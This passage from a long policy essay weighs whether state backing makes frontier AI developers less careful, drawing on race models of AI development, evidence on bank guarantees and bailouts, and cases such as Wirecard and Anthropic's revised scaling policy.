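Participants who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is fragile because it was barely significant in one version of the analysis, not significant in another, and came from a test that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with a lead raising the odds that they would choose Unsafe again. A lead may therefore encourage care only in developers that are already careful.

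The opponent's last move had a more reliable effect. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing it too were about 80 per cent higher. This matters for backing because putting one developer ahead leaves its rivals behind. A state that helps its champion get ahead may make the champion safer but its rivals more reckless, and the champion may then take less care in response.

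The experiment also casts some doubt on the formula for care, in which the developer's own share of the loss is decisive. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent. If developers behave at all like these participants, backing may affect their care more by changing their positions in the race than by changing their share of the loss, though a company with lawyers and auditors may weigh its risks better than a volunteer in a game.

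### The value effect

A developer takes extra care to protect valuable future backing from the state, which is called the value effect. Suppose the state pays half the cost of an accident but also provides contracts and goodwill worth 100 over the coming years, which it would withdraw after an accident. The developer would then lose 100 in damage and 100 in future backing. This is the same 200 that it would have lost without any cover, so care returns to 0.75 and the risk to 1.25 per cent.

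In *Bank bailouts*, Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2003) studied a central bank that commits in advance to rescuing banks in certain circumstances, such as a severe shock to the whole economy. A bank that expects to survive bad luck has a more valuable future, and therefore more to lose by failing through its own recklessness. In the working-paper version, Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999) concluded that this effect outweighs the moral hazard of such a policy.

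The result holds only if the rescue is for bad luck. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016) point out in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* that earlier work dealt with risks outside a bank's control. Insuring owners against a risk they fully control can only make their incentives worse. For a frontier developer, a collapse in the market for chip loans might count as bad luck, but an accident with its own model usually would not. A government would also have to tell the two apart, which is difficult if a financial shock and a careless release happen in the same month.

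Cordella and colleagues also examine guarantees that protect a bank's lenders but not its owners. Suppose a project costs $100 million, all of it borrowed, and pays $130 million if it succeeds. If lenders want $20 million in interest, success leaves the owners $10 million. If a guarantee lowers the interest to $5 million, success leaves them $25 million, so they have more reason to make sure the project works. But lenders with a guarantee no longer charge reckless borrowers more. The guarantee makes a bank less careful overall only if enough of its lenders could see its risks and adjust their rates to match.

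If a frontier developer is so secretive that lenders can observe how much care it takes no better than the government can, guaranteeing its loans removes little discipline from lenders. Cordella and colleagues say their model could apply to some extent to large companies outside banking, which are often as opaque as banks.

The favourable result disappears, however, when the borrower chooses how much to borrow. A guarantee then leads it to put in less of its own money, and it takes more risk in every case. Capital rules limit how far banks can reduce their own stake, but no equivalent rules apply to AI developers. The OpenAI "backstop" would have been a guarantee of this kind, since its attraction was that OpenAI could borrow more.

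### Several effects at once

A single package of backing can change all these numbers. Let k be the sensitivity of the race to care (0.2 at first), V the prize, and W the future backing that an accident would forfeit. Then

1 − c = 2.5 × k × V / [200 × (1 − f) + W]

| Backing in the example | Care | Accident risk for each developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.25% |
| State pays half the accident cost | 0.50 | 5% |
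| Prize doubles to 200 | 0.50 | 5% |
| Race becomes half as sensitive to care | 0.875 | 0.3% |
| State pays half, and an accident forfeits backing worth 100 | 0.75 | 1.25% |
| State pays half and the prize doubles | 0 | 20% |
| All four changes together | 0.75 | 1.25% |

Half cover and a doubled prize each produce a risk of 5 per cent, but because the effects multiply, together they eliminate care. With all four changes, the risk is the same as with no backing. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers, but it shows that a government's generosity alone does not determine whether its developers will be more or less careful. That depends on what a developer must do to receive the backing and what would make it lose the backing.

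### When the state makes computing power cheaper

In the example a lead simply appears. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how a developer might get one by buying cheaper computing power, or compute. Each developer splits its compute between performance, which helps it win, and safety. Performance p and safety s are

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

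s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

B and A are the developer's productivity at each task, while β and α measure how strongly output at each task responds to more compute. The last term allows for the possibility that more capable systems are harder to make safe. The larger θ is, the more an increase in performance reduces safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The odds that it does not cause a disaster are s to 1, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance. A disaster harms every developer, whoever caused it.

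If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by m > 1, its safety changes by a factor of m^(α − θβ), which is below 1 when θ > α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines how the price of compute affects the safety of a race between identical developers. When θ > α/β, raising the price for everyone makes the race safer, so a general subsidy makes it more dangerous. When θ < α/β, the subsidy makes the race safer.

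With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. If a developer with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster quadruples its compute and keeps the same split, its performance doubles. When θ is 2, s falls from 9 to 4.5 and the chance of a disaster rises to about 18 per cent. When θ is 0.5, s rises to about 12.7 and the chance falls to about 7 per cent.

Whether state backing raises or lowers safety therefore depends on how safety improves with compute, which is poorly understood. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on this than on how performance improves with compute. The tax credit that OpenAI wants for data centres, for example, could lower safety by letting every competitor buy performance faster than it can make that performance safe.

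The effect of subsidising a single developer depends on the size of the subsidy. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy reduces safety, because the developer uses it to improve performance while its rival is still close behind. As the subsidy grows, the rival eventually can no longer compete. The favoured developer can then spend its cheap compute on safety, and the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 per cent as its price of compute approaches zero. This is the lead effect again, but it requires a very large lead. Modest help for many champions might therefore reduce safety without giving any of them a large enough lead to restore it.

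Two features of the model limit how reassuring this result is. Jensen and colleagues assume that the reward for winning is fixed. A developer that valued higher performance for its own sake might keep pushing after its rivals had dropped out, and a government that kept asking the developer it backs for more powerful systems would encourage this. The findings also come from solving the model by computer for many chosen parameter values, so they are patterns across those cases rather than general proofs.

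In the model, subsidising the more cautious developer reliably improves safety only if that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its competitor does, and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy can reduce safety, because the less cautious developer cuts corners to keep up. If the developers differ instead in how harmful they expect a disaster to be, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious one. That developer is under less pressure to race once it is ahead, and its more cautious rival is less willing to sacrifice safety to catch up.

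The effect of backing on care also depends on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and having more firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe below a critical number of firms and raises it above that number. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a government might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The American list of more than two dozen champions is not quite a large field of racing developers, since it includes companies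 such as Nvidia that mainly supply them.

### When rivals slow down together

A developer might also hold back because it expects its rival to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

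A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Its conduct depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens, compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α

Below the lower cutoff, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. Above the higher cutoff, the firms pace themselves: once they are level with safety knowledge, they advance no faster than it does. Between the cutoffs, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Slowing down brings lasting safety if each firm expects the other to respond with restraint, but if each expects the other to race regardless, a firm that slows down would gain only a short respite and lose its lead.

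Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and suppose the hazard is 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety. The firms might race or pace, and both would prefer to pace. If the state then rewards capability more generously, raising α to 3, the lower cutoff rises to 1. The hazard is now below that cutoff, so the prize effect has ruled out pacing and the firms race.

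Insurance could also leave racing as the only outcome. Fudenberg and Koh do not include a rescue in their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the state promises to replace half of the future profits that a firm loses in a disaster. The firm would then act as though the hazard were 0.45, which is below the original lower cutoff of 0.5, so only racing would remain. If the state could instead speed up safety research until g reached 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and at the same hazard of 0.9 the firms would pace themselves. State money could therefore support restraint if it funded shared safety research, but the same money would undermine restraint if it were paid as a reward for capability.

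Restraint also depends on how soon a firm can tell that its rival is racing. When a firm's internal models stay hidden until release, it can race for a while before its rival notices, and it keeps the resulting lead even if the rival then starts racing too. A longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, except where the danger is high enough for firms to pace anyway. Secret government work might lengthen this delay by hiding progress from rivals.

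Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a companion model in which stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. If they learn too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens when each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is the type that never stops. A state could create that suspicion by announcing that its champion must win, because to a rival, a company whose government will not let it stop is no different from one that does not want to stop.

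Both models have only two firms, which start out alike and care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to pace themselves.

### Gan's 18 and 69 months

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up three companies during "takeoff", a period that begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Takeoff lasts an estimated 18 months when the companies race. It would last 69 months if a common rule set the same research effort for all three to maximise their joint value.

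The 18 months is an assumption, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at that speed. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their compute into making models more capable and 5 per cent into safety, that their compute doubles every six months, and that half of the industry's final value is a prize for the winner. Gan then calculates how strongly the prize must depend on arriving early for the companies to choose the assumed speed, and finds that a one-year head start must multiply a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

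In the model, a racing company accepts one more month of delay only if the month removes 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard. Impatience for profit accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds for the industry. The remaining 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize. Under the common rule, the prize no longer depends on speed and the danger to the whole industry counts, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough to justify the delay.

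The 69-month path is close to a pause, because companies would spend only 0.06 per cent of their compute on capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the path would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

In Gan's model, the effect of state backing on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether it raises the prize for winning or the stake that each company keeps, win or lose, if there is no catastrophe. Suppose the prize is initially worth three times each company's stake. If backing triples the prize, the prize makes up three quarters of the industry's total value, the companies race as hard as the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent. If backing instead triples each stake, the prize makes up only a quarter of the total, and the chance is about 49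 per cent. Both policies add the same amount to that total. Tripling the prize produces a prize effect, while tripling the stakes produces something close to a value effect, because a company keeps the support unless there is a catastrophe, even if it loses the race.

These percentages depend on the assumed starting chance of catastrophe and are not forecasts. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers the chance to about 4 per cent, and competition for the prize explains less than half of the difference on average. If the starting chance is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition can reproduce the assumed behaviour. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent, although Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

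Companies in the model also choose only how fast to go, not how much safety work to do. When Gan raises the share of compute that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed.

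### A catastrophe that no state can insure

No state can compensate a developer for a catastrophe that destroys it, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no state to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that private insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. It recommends that a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, cover a few major developers for these risks. So if a developer fears its own destruction most, state backing would seem to give it no reason to be less careful about the worst accidents.

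This is correct about direct cover, but a developer may not be able to choose a separate level of care for each size of accident. In a version of the illustrative race, one accident in ten destroys the developer and costs its owners 200, the company's whole value, with no help from the state. The other nine are survivable and also cost 200, but the state pays half. An accident then costs the developer 110 on average, instead of 200 without backing. Its care falls from 0.75 to about 0.55, and its risk of an accident rises from 1.25 to about 4.1 per cent. The risk of an accident that destroys the developer rises in proportion, from 0.125 to about 0.41 per cent, so state backing more than triples the risk of an accident it does not cover.

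That conclusion holds only if the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. Some probably do, such as testing whether a model follows instructions in unfamiliar situations. Others are more specialised, so a developer with cover for lawsuits over defamation or copyright might check less for those problems and still guard its most dangerous models as closely as before.

It also assumes that fear of destruction restrains a developer in the first place. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race it may not. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes ruin that costs both players D. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the two payoffs are

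deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin is the same whether the player or the rival deploys, so it cancels when the player compares the two. The player deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the ruin would be. With V at 20, I at 10, D at 1,000 and a 90 per cent chance of safety, deploying first has an expected value of −92, while letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −100. Dziuda gave UChicago News the same explanation, that firms might race for something with a negative expected value because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

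Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AI race, waiting offers no protection because the rival will deploy anyway. But if the rival would hold back too, both players would get zero, which is far better than −92. The cancellation also fails if the rival would take longer and deploy a safer system. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, both sides can hold back, and the fear of a shared disaster can stop a race. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a developer believes its rival would respond to restraint.

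Losses that fall only on the developer responsible do not cancel out. Tan shows that a private liability of twice D would remove every case in which players deploy at an expected loss. No company could pay such a sum after a catastrophe, and limited liability would protect its shareholders from most of it. Tan replies that liability deters developers before the release. A developer about to release an unsafe system does not know whether a failure would be survivable, so a large penalty for survivable failures also discourages releases that would end in unsurvivable ones. A state that shielded the developer it backs from ordinary damages would remove that penalty, and with it some of the protection against unsurvivable accidents.

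## What guaranteed banks and other protected firms have done

In theory, state backing can make a developer more or less careful, depending on the terms of the backing. Frontier developers are few and have not had backing for long, so most of the evidence on which effect is stronger comes from other industries, especially banking. Governments have guaranteed and rescued many banks, and sometimes withdrawn their guarantees, and a bank's loan records show the risks it took.

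### German savings banks after 2001

Until 2001 German public authorities guaranteed the debts of the country's savings banks, which lend to households and small firms in their own districts. Private banks complained that this let the savings banks borrow too cheaply. A dispute over European state aid rules ended on 17 July 2001 with the loss of the guarantees. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, compared the savings banks' lending before and after the change. No financial crisis had prompted it, and the banks were too small to count on a rescue without the formal guarantee. The study is close to an ideal comparison for AI because it follows the same firms with and without protection.

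The 2012 working-paper version covers 452 savings banks and 87,702 business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. Gropp and colleagues gave each borrower a Z-score, which combines profits, sales, net worth and other balance-sheet figures into a single measure of safety. After the guarantees ended, the average borrower's score was 7.7 per cent higher and the average loan was 17.5 per cent smaller. The banks also charged 0.88 percentage points more interest, even though their customers had become safer. Borrowers' average scores improved the most at banks that had previously lent to riskier customers.

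Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 probably does not explain the savings banks' caution, because 877 other German banks that the change did not affect became riskier over the same years. The extra yield investors demanded on savings banks' bonds also rose, from an average of 0.45 percentage points in the twelve weeks before the announcement to 0.51 in the twelve weeks after, while the yield on other banks' bonds hardly moved.

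The same reform seems to have had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, the larger regional banks owned by the German states and the savings banks. Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, studied 1,578 large corporate loans from 1997 to 2008. Before July 2001 the Landesbanken's borrowers were about as risky as those of other banks. Afterwards they became riskier, with Z-scores falling by about half a point relative to other banks' borrowers, and the Landesbanken charged about half a percentage point less than other banks. The Landesbanken facing the largest cuts in their credit ratings shifted furthest towards risky borrowers.

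Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the value effect described in the last section. The reform immediately made the Landesbanken's future business less valuable, so they had less to lose by failing. But they could still issue guaranteed bonds until July 2005, so their lenders had little reason to watch them more closely. A government that announced years in advance that it would stop backing a developer might create the same combination.

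But the savings banks had the same four years of grace, so timing alone does not explain why they would have become more careful. Their funding may explain some of the difference, since they relied mainly on insured deposits while the Landesbanken relied on bonds. Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, found that the savings banks instead took more risk, because the Landesbanken passed on their higher borrowing costs and so reduced the savings banks' future profits. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler have the advantage of having looked directly at who received the loans, but given the contrary result, the reform is good evidence of moral hazard rather than conclusive proof.

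### Banks that expected a rescue

Frontier developers have no formal guarantee, so evidence about expected rescues is closer to their situation. This evidence is harder to collect because every bank that receives a rescue is already in trouble. A simple comparison would therefore show that rescued banks are riskier even if the prospect of rescue had changed nobody's behaviour.

*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) deals with this problem in two steps, using German data from 1995 to 2006. It first estimates each bank's chance of rescue if it got into trouble, using regional political conditions, which affect whether a rescue happens but should not directly affect how a bank lends. It then tests whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often. When the expected chance of rescue rose from well below average to well above it (a change of two standard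 deviations), the probability of serious trouble rose from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent.

According to the 2011 working-paper version, which covers all 3,517 German banks, the rescue money came from the banking associations' own insurance funds, not from taxpayers. So the finding concerns rescue regardless of who pays for it. Dam and Koetter also tested measures supervisors could take. Action against a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, reduced the extra risk that came from expecting a rescue. Penalties reduced it somewhat, and warnings did not reduce it.

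In the American rescue of 2008, the government rejected some banks' applications for federal capital. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, compared approved banks with similar banks that were rejected. Of the 521 listed firms in the 2012 version of the study, 416 applied and 329 won approval. After approval, banks granted more mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income, and moved their investments from Treasury bonds towards riskier securities. Their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4 per cent relative to the rejected banks.

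The approved banks looked safer on paper because their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6 per cent. Regulators' ratios did not reflect the added risk because most of it lay within a single class of assets, where a risky mortgage counts much the same as a sound one. Similarly, if a government judged AI developers by a few standard safety tests, a developer could improve its scores while taking more risk in ways the tests did not cover.

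Banks that were approved but never received the money made a similar shift. Duchin and Sosyura take this as a sign that approval itself mattered, because it led banks to believe the government was likely to protect them again. If so, naming a company a national champion could change its conduct even without funding.

The main weakness of the study is that the government did not pick banks at random and may have approved those that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to correct for this by using banks' connections to politicians on the House finance committees, which made approval more likely, and got similar results. The study also leaves out seventeen of the largest banks and covers only a couple of years after the crisis. A later study by Del Viva and colleagues, summarised in Esade's *Risky business*, covers 1980 to 2014 and also concludes that bailouts encourage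 recipient banks to take risks.

### The effect on competitors

A guarantee can also change the behaviour of firms that do not have one. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011) found in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* that this effect was larger than the effect on the guaranteed firms. The 2010 working-paper version uses 2003 data for more than 5,000 banks in 30 rich countries.

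They first estimated each bank's chance of a rescue from its credit ratings. One method compares a rating that ignores outside help with one that includes it. If the first implies a 2 per cent chance of default and the second 0.5 per cent, outside help is expected to prevent three in four defaults, so the chance of rescue is 75 per cent. They then added up the market shares of each bank's competitors, weighting each share by that competitor's chance of rescue. A bank would score 0.4 if competitors with 40 per cent of the market were certain to be rescued and the others had no chance of it.

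When this score rose by 0.1, a bank's problem loans rose by 0.56 percentage points as a share of its assets, a large increase given the average of 2.82 per cent. Banks that were themselves protected showed no general sign of taking more risk, except for publicly owned ones.

Hakenes and Schnabel, in *Banks without Parachutes*, had already explained why protecting a bank might lead its competitors to take more risk. A protected bank can borrow cheaply, so it expands and offers customers better terms. Its competitors have to match those terms, which reduces their profits. They then have less to lose by failing and more reason to gamble. The data fit this account, since banks with more protected competitors earned lower interest margins, and banks with lower margins took more risk.

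The evidence comes from a single year, so it compares different banks and countries rather than following the same banks over time. It is also hard to reconcile with the German reform. If protected savings banks had been pushing their competitors to take more risk, those competitors should have become safer once the savings banks lost their guarantees, but they became riskier. The recession may have hidden an improvement.

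If the result is right, a government that looks for moral hazard only at the developer it backs might find a careful company and conclude that the policy was safe, while the main damage was happening at other developers in the race. Some of these could be in other countries, where the government has no power to inspect them.

In the illustrative race from the last section, suppose an accident would cost an unbacked developer future profits worth 100, on top of the damage of 200. Its risk of an accident is then about 0.56 per cent. If a subsidised competitor cuts its prices until those future profits disappear, the unbacked developer's risk more than doubles, to 1.25 per cent, even though its government has given it nothing.

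This mechanism differs from the one in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where players tended to take more risk when they fell behind. A developer that is level with its rivals but losing money might also be tempted to cut corners. A developer with rich owners, though, may be able to lose money for years without feeling that its future is worth less, so the pressure from losses would probably affect independent companies more than a division of Google.

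### The soft budget constraint

Outside banking, the closest idea to an implicit guarantee is the soft budget constraint, a term the Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies. These firms could keep spending more than they earned because the state would cover the difference with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or favourable prices. Kornai argued that expecting help changes how firms behave. A single unforeseen rescue has little effect, but a firm that counts on being rescued will care less about its costs, invest too much and put its effort into persuading officials instead of customers.

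Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later showed why even a sensible government may find it hard to refuse a project more money. Suppose a government has spent $10 billion on a project that turns out to be worthless without another $5 billion, and worth $8 billion with it. The government would not have started the project if it had known this, but once the first $10 billion is gone, spending the other $5 billion leaves it $3 billion better off than stopping. Managers can foresee this, so they have little reason to avoid bad projects.

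A government could also find it hard to refuse more money for a half-finished data centre. The White House promised "no federal bailout for AI" in November 2025, when no frontier developer was about to fail. That promise would be harder to keep if large sums had already gone into buildings and chips that needed only a little more money to be usable, especially if the government's own stake had grown.

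The East India Company was an early example of a private company that its government could not easily let fail. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and from 1767 it paid the British government £400,000 a year. Its shareholders voted themselves higher dividends while its military costs rose. A famine then struck Bengal, unsold tea piled up in London, and a credit crisis in 1772 left the Company unable to pay its debts. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Tea Act, which helped it sell its surplus tea in the American colonies.

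The Company got into trouble before anyone had promised to rescue it, so this is not a clear case of moral hazard. It is better evidence of why governments rescue companies. Ministers had come to depend on the Company's payments and could not easily replace its rule in Bengal. The loan came with a cap on dividends, and the Regulating Act of 1773 gave the government more say over how the Company ran its territories. Even so, the Company needed relief again about ten years later, after expensive wars in India, and in 1784 Parliament placed it under a government Board of Control.

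### Wirecard and protection from critics

A government can also protect a company from scrutiny. The German payments company Wirecard joined the DAX, the country's main share index, in 2018. Many Germans saw it as a rare home-grown success in technology. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* began to report suspicions of false accounting at its Singapore office, and the share price fell sharply.

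BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by acting against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists and several investors for suspected market manipulation. That September, Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke up for the company's plans during a visit to China. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency. Prosecutors later dropped the case against the journalists.

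The fraud had begun before 2019, so state protection did not cause it. That protection may have prolonged the fraud, because the ban suggested to investors that the regulator trusted the company more than its accusers. The government later let Wirecard go bankrupt, which shows that a state can shield a national champion from criticism without guaranteeing its survival.

This kind of protection could matter more in AI than a financial rescue. Governments struggle to judge how careful a developer is, and much of what they know may come from employees, journalists and outside researchers. If officials treat these people as enemies of a strategic industry, they lose a source of warnings. Wirecard's accounts eventually had to add up, but a developer that skips precautions may have no accident for years, so nothing would expose the lapse.

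### Measuring an implicit guarantee

No contract records an implicit guarantee, but it should show up in what lenders charge. Suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and its lenders would then lose 60 per cent of their money. They need about 1.2 percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they think there is an even chance that the government would repay them in full, they need only 0.6. In general,

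extra interest = chance of failure × (1 − chance of rescue) × share lost without a rescue

Someone who can estimate the chance of failure and the share of the loan that would be lost can therefore work out from the interest rate how likely lenders think a rescue is. Estimating the chance of failure is the difficult part. It has to be done separately, for example from the behaviour of the company's shares, because a low interest rate may simply mean that the company is safe.

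Researchers can also measure how much the interest rate changes when a company becomes riskier. In the example, a rise in the chance of failure from 2 to 4 per cent adds 1.2 percentage points of interest with no hope of rescue, but only 0.6 with an even chance of one. Anginer (2014) told a Senate committee that the link between risk and borrowing costs was 75 per cent weaker for the largest American financial institutions than for small and medium-sized ones. The expectation of rescue lowered the largest institutions' borrowing costs by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 1990 and 2012. On $100 billion of debt, that would save $300 million a year.

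These expectations can change. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, in *The End of Market Discipline*, extended the bond data to 2020 and found no such difference between large and small firms after 2012, once the Dodd-Frank Act had reformed American financial regulation. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimated that lenders to the largest American banks thought a bailout much less likely after the financial crisis. Allowing for the risk of insolvency, these banks' costs of borrowing in wholesale markets were about 170 per cent higher after the crisis than before it. In the formula above, the extra interest would rise by that much if the chance of rescue fell from 70 to 19 per cent. So governments that had just carried out enormous rescues seem to have persuaded lenders that they might not rescue banks again.

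No published estimate of this kind appears to exist for any frontier developer. The obvious event to study is OpenAI's "backstop" remark of 5 November 2025. A study could compare the bonds of companies that build data centres for OpenAI, such as Oracle, with those of similar companies that do not, as Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler did with German banks. But OpenAI withdrew the remark the same day and the White House ruled out a bailout the next day, which leaves very little time to detect a change.

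The remark could also have affected lenders in opposite ways, because a company that mentions a government backstop may seem both more likely to get one and more likely to need one. If lenders' estimate of the chance of failure rose from 2 to 3 per cent and their estimate of the chance of rescue rose from zero to one in three, the extra interest would stay at 1.2 points. An unchanged bond price would therefore not show that lenders had ignored the remark.

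Even a good estimate would measure what lenders believe, but moral hazard depends on what managers believe. It would also cover only the chance that the government would pay the company's debts, not whether managers expected protection from lawsuits or regulators.

### How far the bank evidence applies to AI

The bank studies apply most directly to a developer's financial risks. A developer that borrows heavily for data centres is much like a bank that makes risky loans, because it keeps the profit if demand is strong but may leave lenders or the government with the loss if demand is weak. These studies give good reason to expect that a guarantee would lead such a developer to borrow and build more.

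The bank evidence applies less directly to AI accidents. A state guarantee does harm by removing the pressure that depositors and bondholders would otherwise put on a reckless bank. Most of the people whom an AI accident might injure have lent the developer nothing, so they never put that pressure on it. The prospect of lawsuits, fines, lost customers and damage to its own business restrains the developer, and a promise to repay its lenders removes none of these. A promise to shield it from lawsuits would remove one, but none of these bank studies tested that kind of protection.

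Losses also spread differently in banking and AI. When a bank fails because of its own bad loans, its competitors may survive and even gain its customers, whereas a severe AI accident could harm every developer. The bank studies measure how firms respond to losses that someone else can cover, so they provide little direct evidence about catastrophes that nobody could cover.

Other differences suggest that the effect in AI could be larger than in banking. German and American banks took more risk even though supervisors examined their books and set minimum levels of capital. Frontier developers face much lighter supervision, and outsiders can judge the risk of a loan more easily than the safety of a new model. A developer that delays a release may also fear losing its place in the industry, whereas a bank that turned down a risky borrower lost only one customer.

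Effects as large as those found at banks would be very hard to detect among so few AI developers. Suppose six frontier developers each had a 6.6 per cent chance of a serious accident every year without backing and a 9.4 per cent chance with it, the rates Dam and Koetter found for trouble at German banks. Over ten years we would expect about four accidents without backing and about six with it, and luck alone could easily produce a difference of two. Evidence on AI therefore has to come mainly from what developers do before any accident, such as how long they test a model and whether they keep their own safety commitments.

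## Emboldenment: have backed AI developers taken greater risks?

The claim that state backing has emboldened frontier developers combines four premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. The developer expects its government to protect it.
2. The protection covers the loss that the risk could cause.
3. The developer takes a risk that it would otherwise have refused.
4. It takes the risk because it expects the protection.

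Suppose a developer cuts the testing of a new model from six weeks to three, and a lawsuit from people the model harms would cost it $1 billion. If its managers expect the state to help with foreign fines but not with damages at home, they still expect the company to bear that loss. If they would have cut the testing anyway to beat a competitor, state backing did not cause the cut. Even someone who finds each premise plausible should be cautious about the argument that backing emboldens developers. If each of its four premises is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 24 per cent.

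### Four other reasons to take risks

A developer may shorten its tests because a competitor is about to release a better model, whether or not a government backs it. Governments may also pick companies that already took more risks, which is the adverse selection that insurers worry about. Or a government may ask for fewer limits on a model as a condition of a contract, in which case the developer drops a precaution to please a customer and may expect no help if something goes wrong. Finally, a developer may believe that its models are safe, and would take the same risk even if it had to bear every loss itself.

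These explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | When care should fall | Who should take the most risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emboldenment | After a developer comes to expect protection, with a recovery if it loses it | The best-protected developers, and only with losses that the protection covers |
| Pressure from competitors | When a competitor catches up or pulls ahead | Developers that are behind or in a close race, backed or not |
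| Selection of bold companies | Before the backing arrives, with no change afterwards | Backed developers, at every date |
| Government demands for fewer limits | During negotiations over a contract | Government suppliers, and only in the uses the government wants |
| Optimism | When tests or experience reassure the developer | Developers whose leaders worry least, backed or not |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a large state contract can add to competitive pressure through the prize effect. State backing would then be a cause of risk even if developers did not expect protection.

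### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Most of the evidence on timing comes from safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they will respond. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones. In its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

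Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic still commits to keeping its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do. But it had also committed to future security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and it now only recommends such security to the whole industry.

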